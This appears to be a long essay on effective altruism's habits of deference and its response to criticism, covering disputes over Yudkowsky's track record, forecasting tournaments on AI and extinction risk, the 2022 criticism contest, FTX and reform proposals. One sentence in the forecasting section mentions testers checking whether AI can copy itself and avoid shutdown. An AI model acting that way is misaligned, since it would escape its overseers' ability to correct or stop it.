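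A commenter called Emrik pointed out a flaw in giving everybody's opinion equal weight. Suppose two people both start at 50% on some claim, and separate pieces of evidence take one to 80% and the other to 70%. Averaging their estimates gives 75%, but each has evidence that the other lacks, so they should combine it by multiplying their odds. Odds of 4 to 1 and 7 to 3 multiply to 28 to 3, or about 90%. If both had taken their evidence from the same report, the second opinion would add little or nothing. How much weight an opinion deserves therefore depends on where it came from, and members of a community can't find that out if people don't say when they are deferring.

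### Yudkowsky's track record

The sharpest dispute was over how much to defer to Yudkowsky. In April 2022 he published an essay suggesting that humanity was almost certain to die from misaligned AI and could only hope to "die with dignity". In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who was clever and had thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel himself put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage.

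Garfinkel listed what he considered dramatic and overconfident predictions by Yudkowsky. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably wipe out humanity. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers with little computing power writing an AI that would improve itself and rapidly transform the world. Progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel called his own examples cherry-picked and said a fuller survey would reflect better on Yudkowsky.

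Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected that Yudkowsky had been one of the world's best thinkers on a very hard subject. He argued that cautious people have cleaner records largely because they made no big claims, and that anyone who contributes to a new field should be expected to have a mixed record. Ngo also noted that EA had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, but this is weak evidence if effective altruists were deferring to him.

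Garfinkel answered that an original thinker need not be good at judging probabilities. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, explained why the probabilities matter. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing an engineered pandemic helps in only one case in 10,000. Someone who puts the risk below 50% should discount work on pandemics by less than a factor of two. Ngo replied that people should correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then give weight to his worldview as a whole, because his estimates depend on one another. This is good advice for a researcher choosing which ideas to explore, but a funder dividing money between AI and pandemics still has to decide how large the correction should be, and a poor track record is relevant to that.

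Garfinkel later conceded that his post had not adequately supported its main conclusion, because it never properly weighed Yudkowsky's errors against his long experience. He stood by his claim that deference to Yudkowsky shaped many people's views, citing the strong reaction to the "dignity" essay, which contained no substantial new arguments. The reaction does suggest that Yudkowsky's opinion influenced people independently of his arguments, though a founder of the field publicly giving up hope would have been news even to readers who had evaluated every argument themselves.

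### When to trust the in-group

In *Ingroup Deference*, the economist Philip Trammell asked when effective altruists should trust one another more than they trust outsiders. He had long thought they never should, but reconsidered after the movement seemed to have been ahead of others on Covid and AI.

Trammell began from a theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Suppose two people start from the same probabilities, each knows that the other is rational, each knows that the other knows this, and so on. Then they cannot knowingly disagree, because each would adjust on learning the other's opinion. Trammell concluded that nobody can dismiss a sceptic such as Mark Zuckerberg just because Yudkowsky has studied AI risk for longer. Zuckerberg knows roughly what Yudkowsky thinks and remains unconvinced, which is some evidence against Yudkowsky's view.

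Insiders may still know something useful about how a belief arose. In Trammell's example, half the population starts by assigning a claim a probability of 1/3 and the other half assigns it 1/2. A researcher studies the claim and announces 1/2. Everyone knows that her research had a 1 in 10 chance of raising her probability by 1/6 and an 8 in 10 chance of leaving it unchanged. A stranger should therefore think it eight times more likely that she started at 1/2 and stayed there than that she started at 1/3 and moved up. He should raise his own probability by only a ninth of 1/6, or 1/54. A friend who knows that she started at 1/3 should raise his by the full 1/6.

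Trammell's rule is to move towards the community's views when its unusual beliefs came from research more than an outsider would guess, and away from them when they came from research less than an outsider would guess. He gave effective altruists' views on explosive economic growth from AI much more weight than other people's, because he thought they had started with ordinary expectations and changed their minds. He gave less weight to their views on polyamory. He gave only slightly more weight to their views on extinction from AI, because many had worried about it before doing much research, and people who found the idea crazy had tended to leave. The rule's weakness is that it relies on insiders to judge how their own friends formed their beliefs, and they may remember that history too kindly.

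### Saying whose opinion it is

The usual remedy is for people to report two estimates. The first, called an independent impression, is what they would believe based only on the evidence they have assessed, without considering others' opinions. The second takes those opinions into account. For example, someone might say that the arguments they have read suggest a 30% risk, but that people they trust say 10%, so they act as if it were 15%. In the cascade, this would mean copying the crowd while also announcing one's own signal, so that the group can count the signals and each person still benefits from deferring.

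Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher, added that people should say why they are deferring. For example, an employee may follow a manager's plan because the manager is in charge, without believing the assumptions behind it. Cotton-Barratt thought EA organisations were reluctant to ask for this. Leaders who can't ask staff to follow a plan they doubt may instead pressure them to believe in it, which he considered worse for both coordination and people's judgement.

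Impressions are hard to keep independent because people hear the arguments that others chose to pass on. Emrik warned that technical reasons can become an excuse for trusting the person who gives them. Two people may each assess the same report carefully and still accept all its mistakes.

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), Sam Clarke suspected that everything the community knew about timelines came from the same ten or so people, while members treated one another's forecasts as independent. That October he asked forum users to name the three people or sources they deferred to most, and 91 replied. The two most common answers were their own independent impressions and Ajeya Cotra, an Open Philanthropy researcher who had written an influential forecast. Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy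 came next, each named at most half as often as either.

Clarke and a colleague grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views rested on similar assumptions, so the list had fewer independent sources than names. The survey probably also understates deference. Respondents volunteered, and effective altruists admire people who form their own views, so some may have claimed to be more independent than they were. One commenter suggested that the results showed whom people *claim* to defer to.

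The survey covered fewer than a hundred people shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and no one seems to have repeated it. More recent evidence shows what forecasters predicted but not whom they trusted. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks predicted dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Only one of the forecasters it follows moved his date earlier during 2025, but everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. This pattern could come from forecasters copying one another or from each responding separately to the same new AI models.

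### Have the shared beliefs done badly?

A community that defers too much should make large shared mistakes. In *Effective altruism has very good epistemics* (2026), a blogger who works at the research organisation Forethought argues that EA has instead often been right early. He says effective altruists expected AI to matter when most people did not, warned about pandemics before Covid, and defended foreign health aid before the American government cut it. He also says they reject the popular claim that AI uses alarming amounts of water, even though that claim would suit people who fear AI. He adds that meeting MacAskill and Ord made him far more confident in what they say, because he found them brilliant and careful.

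The AI example is strong, but some of the others are weaker. Epidemiologists, for instance, had warned of pandemics for decades. The post also counts the adoption of longtermism as a success, but a commenter objected that longtermism is a commitment to certain values, so no event could have proved it right. Another commenter noted that critics had accused EA of neglecting the politics of aid, and that political decisions then destroyed more aid programmes than EA's donors can replace. Like Garfinkel's list of Yudkowsky's errors, the post's list is flawed because one person chose the examples after seeing the results.

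Forecasts recorded in advance are a fairer test. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran a tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on particular threats, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They forecast dangers from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, explained their reasoning, and could earn money by persuading others.

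According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The experts were not fully independent of EA, since about 42% had attended an EA meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out. One participant thought slow written exchanges were a poor way to change anyone's mind.

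By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
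| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This favours the experts, who were closer to the AI safety community, but it may not mean that they had better judgement in general. They also expected faster progress in green technology than the superforecasters did, and there they were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid change in their own fields, and the AI experts were more accurate because AI did change rapidly.

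Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, as the comparison between a cascade and a vote would suggest.

### From AI progress to extinction

The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, so accuracy on those questions gives little reason to prefer either side's estimate of extinction risk.

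In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in effective altruism had recommended the worried participants. The two groups read, wrote and talked over eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which the institute published in 2024, reports that the worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments had not caused their changes.

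Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of the other side's case does not explain the gap. Different expectations about whether powerful AI will arrive do not explain it either, because both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond human ability, whether it would acquire dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

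Fast progress on benchmarks is relevant to extinction risk because it counts against the sceptics' assumption that the world changes slowly. It is much weaker evidence about AI's goals or society's response. The best question the participants found that would be resolved by 2030 was whether independent testers would find dangerous abilities in AI, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds. This is unusually direct evidence of deference, among the sceptics as much as among the people who fear AI.

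Outsiders have since moved towards the AI safety community's view of how much AI will change the world. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, repeating a question from the previous summer. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

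The panel also considered AI that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. If that happened, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. The leaders polled at the Summit on Existential Security in February mostly gave dates in the early or mid-2030s for a roughly similar milestone.

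The published results do not include an estimate of extinction risk. Among the experts, 57.5% expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, as did 69.8% of the superforecasters.

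## Does the movement change in response to criticism?

Shared mistakes do less damage in a community that finds and corrects them. Effective altruists often say that their community does this, and their best-known evidence is a contest that paid people to criticise the community.

### The 2022 contest

In March 2022, three months after MacAskill had offered to help find money for in-depth criticism, three effective altruists announced the Criticism and Red Teaming Contest. (Red-teaming means assigning or paying people to find the weaknesses in a plan or an argument.) They were Lizka Vaintrob of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the EA Forum; Fin Moorhouse of the Future of Humanity Institute; and Joshua Monrad of the grantmaker Effective Giving. They later published the rules (Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad, 2022). They thought good criticism was scarce because checking other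 people's work is thankless, and that charities need it because, unlike companies, they can fail at their purpose and still raise money. They also feared that EA's habit of questioning could give way to "over-deference" as the movement grew.

The judges would consider how much an entry had changed their minds about something important, and whether it was constructive, focused, novel, open about its evidence and informed by existing replies. The organisers set aside $100,000 and said they might pay a further $100,000 for a single piece likely to change EA's course significantly.

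They received 341 entries. In October the panel awarded $120,000 to 31 of them, and nobody won the extra prize. The winners fall roughly into five groups, although several would fit in more than one.

| What the entry criticised | Winners | Prize money | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations and forecasts | 5 | $47,000 | GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model |
| Causes and strategy | 5 | $9,000 | EA's focus on extreme global warming over moderate warming |
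| Particular organisations | 4 | $16,000 | $200 million of Open Philanthropy grants for criminal justice reform |
| Philosophical foundations | 8 | $31,000 | The usual approach to the ethics of creating new people |
| Culture and practices | 9 | $17,000 | The strain of treating everything in life as a means to doing good |

Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for a review of Cotra's "biological anchors" report, an influential forecast of AI timelines. Cotra used quantities from biology as guides to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the world, then projected when somebody could afford it. Her largest quantity was the computation that animals' nervous systems performed over the whole of evolution. Because evolution produced human intelligence, this figure looks like an upper limit on the computation that a search for intelligence should need.

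Lin argued that the amount of computation evolution used may not be an upper limit on what general intelligence requires. To repeat evolution's search on a computer, a programmer must first define a set of possible designs that includes a suitable one and that a computer can search efficiently. Nobody knows how to do this, and a search through the wrong set could use as much computation as evolution did and find nothing. Lin also doubted that the AI designs of the time would scale up to general intelligence. Her technical argument applied only to feedforward networks, a simple type of neural network. When a commenter pointed out that other types behave very differently, she agreed and said she had meant the argument as an example of how a more rigorous one could go.

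One judge became less convinced by the comparison with evolution. The panel's main complaint was that Lin had shown gaps in Cotra's case without helping people who must make decisions despite them. Lin's doubt about scaling has become harder to defend, because developers have since got far more out of descendants of 2022 designs. That progress doesn't affect her point about the upper limit, which is a matter of logic.

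An entry that won only $1,000 had a clearer practical effect. Joel McGuire, Samuel Dupret and Michael Plant checked GiveWell's estimate of the value of deworming pills and argued that it did not fully account for the benefits fading over time. The judges suspected that the three had overestimated the fading, but Alex Cohen of GiveWell agreed that accounting for it would make deworming look less cost-effective. He said that if GiveWell had made the change earlier, it would have moved between $2 million and $8 million to other grants.

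### Did the contest reward only friendly critics?

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI and rationality, entered a criticism of the contest itself. He listed 21 assumptions he thought effective altruists shared, including utilitarianism, a preference for what can be measured, and the belief that people should plan their lives around their impact. He argued that the rules steered critics away from questioning these assumptions. For example, the organisers defined an important issue as one that affected "our ability to do the most good as a movement", which leaves little room for someone who thinks doing the most good is the wrong aim. They also asked for constructive proposals, which Mowshowitz considered a common way to silence people who have found a problem but not a solution. He admitted that he was describing the impression the rules gave, and that their literal wording was often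 milder.

The results partly support Mowshowitz. Eight winners addressed philosophical foundations, so the panel did not exclude such criticism. But in its published comments, the panel repeatedly faulted the broadest critiques, including Mowshowitz's own $1,000-winning entry, for vague recommendations or for offering no alternative. One panellist suspected that the more an entry attacked EA's foundations, the fewer clear recommendations it offered. If so, a preference for practical advice disadvantaged fundamental critics even if no judge wanted to protect the foundations.

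A commenter on *How Democratic Is Effective Altruism*, a 2025 forum post, counted only four winning entries that criticised effective altruism in the sense an outsider would expect, meaning that they might make a member think less of the movement or consider leaving. This test is stricter than asking whether an entry questioned a philosophical premise, since a philosopher can reject the standard view of population ethics without objecting to how anyone in EA uses power or money.

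Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, described a habit he called "EA judo". When a critic makes a valid point, an effective altruist replies that acting on it would do more good, so the critic has only made the case for EA stronger. This is a fair answer to criticism of the means, since anyone who wants to do the most good should be glad to learn that a charity's figures are wrong. But it is a poor answer to objections about the movement's institutions. If a critic complains that Open Philanthropy has too much influence, defining EA as the aim of doing the most good doesn't address the complaint.

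The panel consisted largely of insiders, including Open Philanthropy's chief of staff, employees and a board member of CEA, and researchers from Oxford institutes close to EA. Judges recused themselves when they had a conflict of interest, but they could not all do so for Mowshowitz's entry, because it criticised the contest itself. Nielsen suggested adding a second panel of people strongly opposed to EA. The organisers limited the problem by giving no judge a veto, which helped entries that some judges disliked. One judge, a left-leaning critic of consequentialism, had expected few thoughtful criticisms of EA's foundations and was pleasantly surprised, but still found well-informed criticism from socialists and anarchists lacking.

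Another judge read 170 entries, called the contest "overall great" and said it had produced dozens of new points. But most entrants repeated one another, and some objections dated from 2011. The judge thought this could mean either that effective altruists ignore their critics or that critics don't read earlier criticism. Almost all the academic papers described EA as it had been around 2015, before its turn to longtermism, which was evidence for the second explanation. But the judge also thought one old complaint had always been true, which is that the ranking of causes depends on very uncertain philosophical questions and effective altruists seldom act as though they know this.

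The same judge argued that a fundamental criticism seldom changes a reader's mind at once and may take about three years to do so, by which time the reader has forgotten where it came from. Karnofsky, for example, once thought that critics should concentrate on the community because EA's core ideas were solid, and later changed his mind. People may well come to doubt their premises this way, but the delay and the forgotten source make the contest's deeper effects almost impossible to measure.

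### Bankman-Fried as a test case

One losing entry soon became famous. In September 2022 a writer using the name Sven Rone argued that EA's dependence on very rich donors such as Bankman-Fried gave its members a reason to adopt views that suited those donors. Rone pointed out that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had covered Bankman-Fried very favourably while he was funding EA. *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried* (Carmichael, 2023) reports that Rone also warned that attacks on the image of Bankman-Fried, FTX or cryptocurrency could damage EA's reputation. A judge listed the entry among the good submissions that had not won, saying it identified an important risk but made some doubtful claims.

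FTX collapsed about six weeks after the results. The staff of its Future Fund resigned on 10 November over what they called possible "deception or dishonesty" (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

FTX was also the contest's announced funder. Vaintrob and colleagues wrote that the prize money would come from a Future Fund programme that let other people choose grants. The organisers planned to contact winners by 8 October, but it is unclear whether everyone received their money before the collapse or whether anyone later had to return it. Some other recipients of Future Fund money tried to repay it before a court could order them to, according to a summary of a Reuters report by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI 2023).

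Hindsight makes Rone's entry look more prophetic than it was. Rone foresaw that a scandal around one donor could hurt the whole movement, but did not predict that FTX was a fraud. Professional investors with much better access to the company missed the fraud too. The entry was one of 341, and readers now remember it because of what happened next. After FTX collapsed, the judge who had praised the entry wrote that it had scored reasonably well, and that hindsight made it hard to say whether it should have won.

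A stronger criticism is that the contest was the wrong way to find out about Bankman-Fried. The organisers discouraged entrants from questioning an individual's conduct or motives, and referred complaints unsuitable for publication to CEA's community health team. This was sensible for an essay competition, but the most useful information was not public. Several effective altruists had worked at Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, in its first months and then left together. By one later account, they were unhappy with the risks he took and his poor safeguards. In March 2023, *Time* reported that people had repeatedly warned EA leaders about him years before the collapse. The movement needed somebody to investigate such warnings, which is closer to what Cremer had asked for.

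### Demands for structural reform

After funders said in the 2021 forum thread that they wanted to support critical work, Cremer sent them a document called *EA Structural Reforms*, written with comments from Kemp. She divided her proposals into two lists. The first contained changes she was fairly sure about, and she wanted EA to hire someone full-time to work out how to carry them out. They included:

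- legal, financial and social support for whistleblowers
- public lists of each institution's funders, and detailed reports of conflicts of interest in grantmaking
- a 50% cut within five years in each institution's reliance on EA money
- collective decisions on grants within five years, after trials with small sums
- a yearly forum where members could vote on which worries a central organisation must answer

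The second list contained ideas that Cremer thought needed more research, such as giving journalists full access to EA institutions and setting up an independent foundation to investigate EA and other philanthropy. She wrote that she had reasons for each proposal but would set them out only if she got a clear signal that it was worth her time. She understandably didn't want to do more unpaid work on proposals that funders might ignore, but her decision left funders with a list of costly changes and little argument for any of them.

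In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (Vox, January 2023), Cremer recalled saying on a podcast the previous May that EA had "a great hunger for and blindness to power". She wrote that she had failed to persuade effective altruists to adopt any of her suggestions. In her view, they had congratulated themselves on the essay contest and written 253 comments about "Democratising Risk" but changed nothing that mattered.

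The same month, a group of anonymous effective altruists posted a very long critique called "Doing EA Better", which borrowed many of Cremer's proposals. In an extract titled *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, they argued that EA welcomes "shallow" critiques and resists "deep" ones. Shallow critiques adjust something within the accepted framework, for example by rating a programme 12% higher, while deep ones suggest EA gets something fundamental wrong, criticise its leading figures, or come from a different political outlook. They said people who make deep critiques risk their funding and careers, so many use pseudonyms or keep quiet.

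The distinction helps to explain why effective altruists and their critics disagree about how open the movement is. Effective altruists think of GiveWell correcting a model, while critics think of the hostility towards "Democratising Risk". But the anonymous authors also counted a critique as deep if it sounded as though an outsider had written it, so a hostile response to a deep critique could be a reaction to its content or its tone. Their main example was Rone's entry, which won no prize, but neither did 309 others. A comment giving reasons to distrust Bankman-Fried was better evidence. They said readers had voted it down so heavily that its author deleted it. On funding, they inferred a penalty for criticism from which projects received grants, how alike the grantmakers were, and what had happened to Cremer and Kemp. They did not identify an application that a funder had rejected because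 of the applicant's criticism.

### Whose money is it?

The most disputed proposal was to let the community decide on grants. *The EA community does not own its donors' money*, a forum post from January 2023, answered that most of the money belonged to Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Open Philanthropy. Reformers would have to persuade them to hand it over, or organise recipients to refuse it, which would put many people's jobs at risk and scare off new donors. The post also predicted that grants would get worse, arguing that Open Philanthropy's leaders were more deeply involved in the important questions than almost anyone else in EA, let alone a group chosen by lottery. It suggested that reformers start with EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker that was more of a community project.

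Moskovitz replied that he had seriously considered Cremer's proposal and would have been glad to share a responsibility he disliked. He dropped the idea because he could not define who would vote. A former business partner, whose organisation favoured choosing decision-makers by lot, told him this method would work only for people who live in one place or for the whole world. Moskovitz feared people would join just to capture the money, and that a membership fee would not stop them. He also expected voters to favour popular causes such as climate change over neglected ones.

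Other commenters questioned whether such a vote would be democratic. One said that effective altruists had no better claim to decide on bed nets than the people in Kenya who sleep under them. Another noted that theorists often justify democracy as a check on states, which can coerce their citizens, whereas a foundation usually can't. These objections apply to giving EA's members power in the name of fairness, but not to spreading decisions among more people to catch more mistakes. Several commenters preferred to do the latter by giving independent grantmakers their own budgets or letting people bet on whether a grant would succeed.

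The donors own the money, so the decision is theirs, but they might still decide better with more help. Cremer had proposed starting with small sums, and Moskovitz's worry about takeovers is much weaker when little money is at stake.

### What had changed by late 2026

Funders kept paying for criticism for a while after FTX collapsed. GiveWell ran its own contest, Change Our Mind, until the end of October 2022. The Future Fund had offered up to $1.5 million for arguments about AI, and after its collapse Open Philanthropy held a similar competition in 2023. One of the top prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets had not priced in transformative AI arriving soon. But the GiveWell and Open Philanthropy contests were about each funder's own research questions, and there seems to have been no second general contest for criticism of EA. In *Prizes for EA red teaming*, a forum user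 asked whether the prizes would return, and understood that they had ended because FTX had funded them.

Members have also gained a say over small amounts of money. In 2023, the EA Forum began holding an annual vote on how to divide a donation fund. In 2024, EA Community Choice let people in the community direct money to projects, which led the forum user huw to call for more experiments in democratic giving. Large grants still depend on professional staff. EA Funds, which the January 2023 post had suggested opening up, is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund run by a new full-time team.

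Reformers made least progress on the concentration of funding, and FTX's collapse set them back. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, Open Philanthropy warned that if FTX's support disappeared, it would have to fund a smaller share of longtermist projects because more projects would compete for its money. A forum post of December 2024 argued that all but small EA organisations would find it nearly impossible to diversify their funding in the short to medium term. "Doing EA Better" had called for the big funders to split into smaller independent bodies within three years. That deadline passed in January 2026, and Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is still the largest funder.

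The movement has mostly relied on voluntary action to address whistleblowing and conflicts of interest. After FTX collapsed, a small working group that included Julia Wise of CEA published advice on raising concerns and choosing board members. Organisations were free to ignore it, and they still set their own rules on conflicts of interest. No central body has the authority to impose a common scheme.

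Effective altruists have adopted corrections and small experiments much more readily than reforms that would take power from donors or directors. This fits the claim that EA resists deep criticism, but those reforms may also have been harder to carry out. GiveWell's staff can correct a deworming estimate themselves and check the result, whereas community control of grants would have required donors' consent, and its supporters never agreed on who the community was. This explanation works less well for whistleblower support, which any large funder could have paid for without giving up control of its grants.

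The argument resumed in April 2025, when Vandaele (2025) posted an essay by Bob Jacobs, a former member who criticized EA's reliance on large donors, its treatment of dissent, and a forum voting system that concentrates influence. One commenter objected that effective altruists had already debated these ideas at length and rejected them for reasons that Jacobs did not address. Another remembered substantial support for many of them and called the earlier debate "inconclusive". This commenter wrote that the lack of action showed only that the few people able to act were unconvinced or busy with other things. A third, who was wary of Jacobs's politics, talked to him privately, and they agreed that EA should translate its material into more languages and fund more people outside the English-speaking world.
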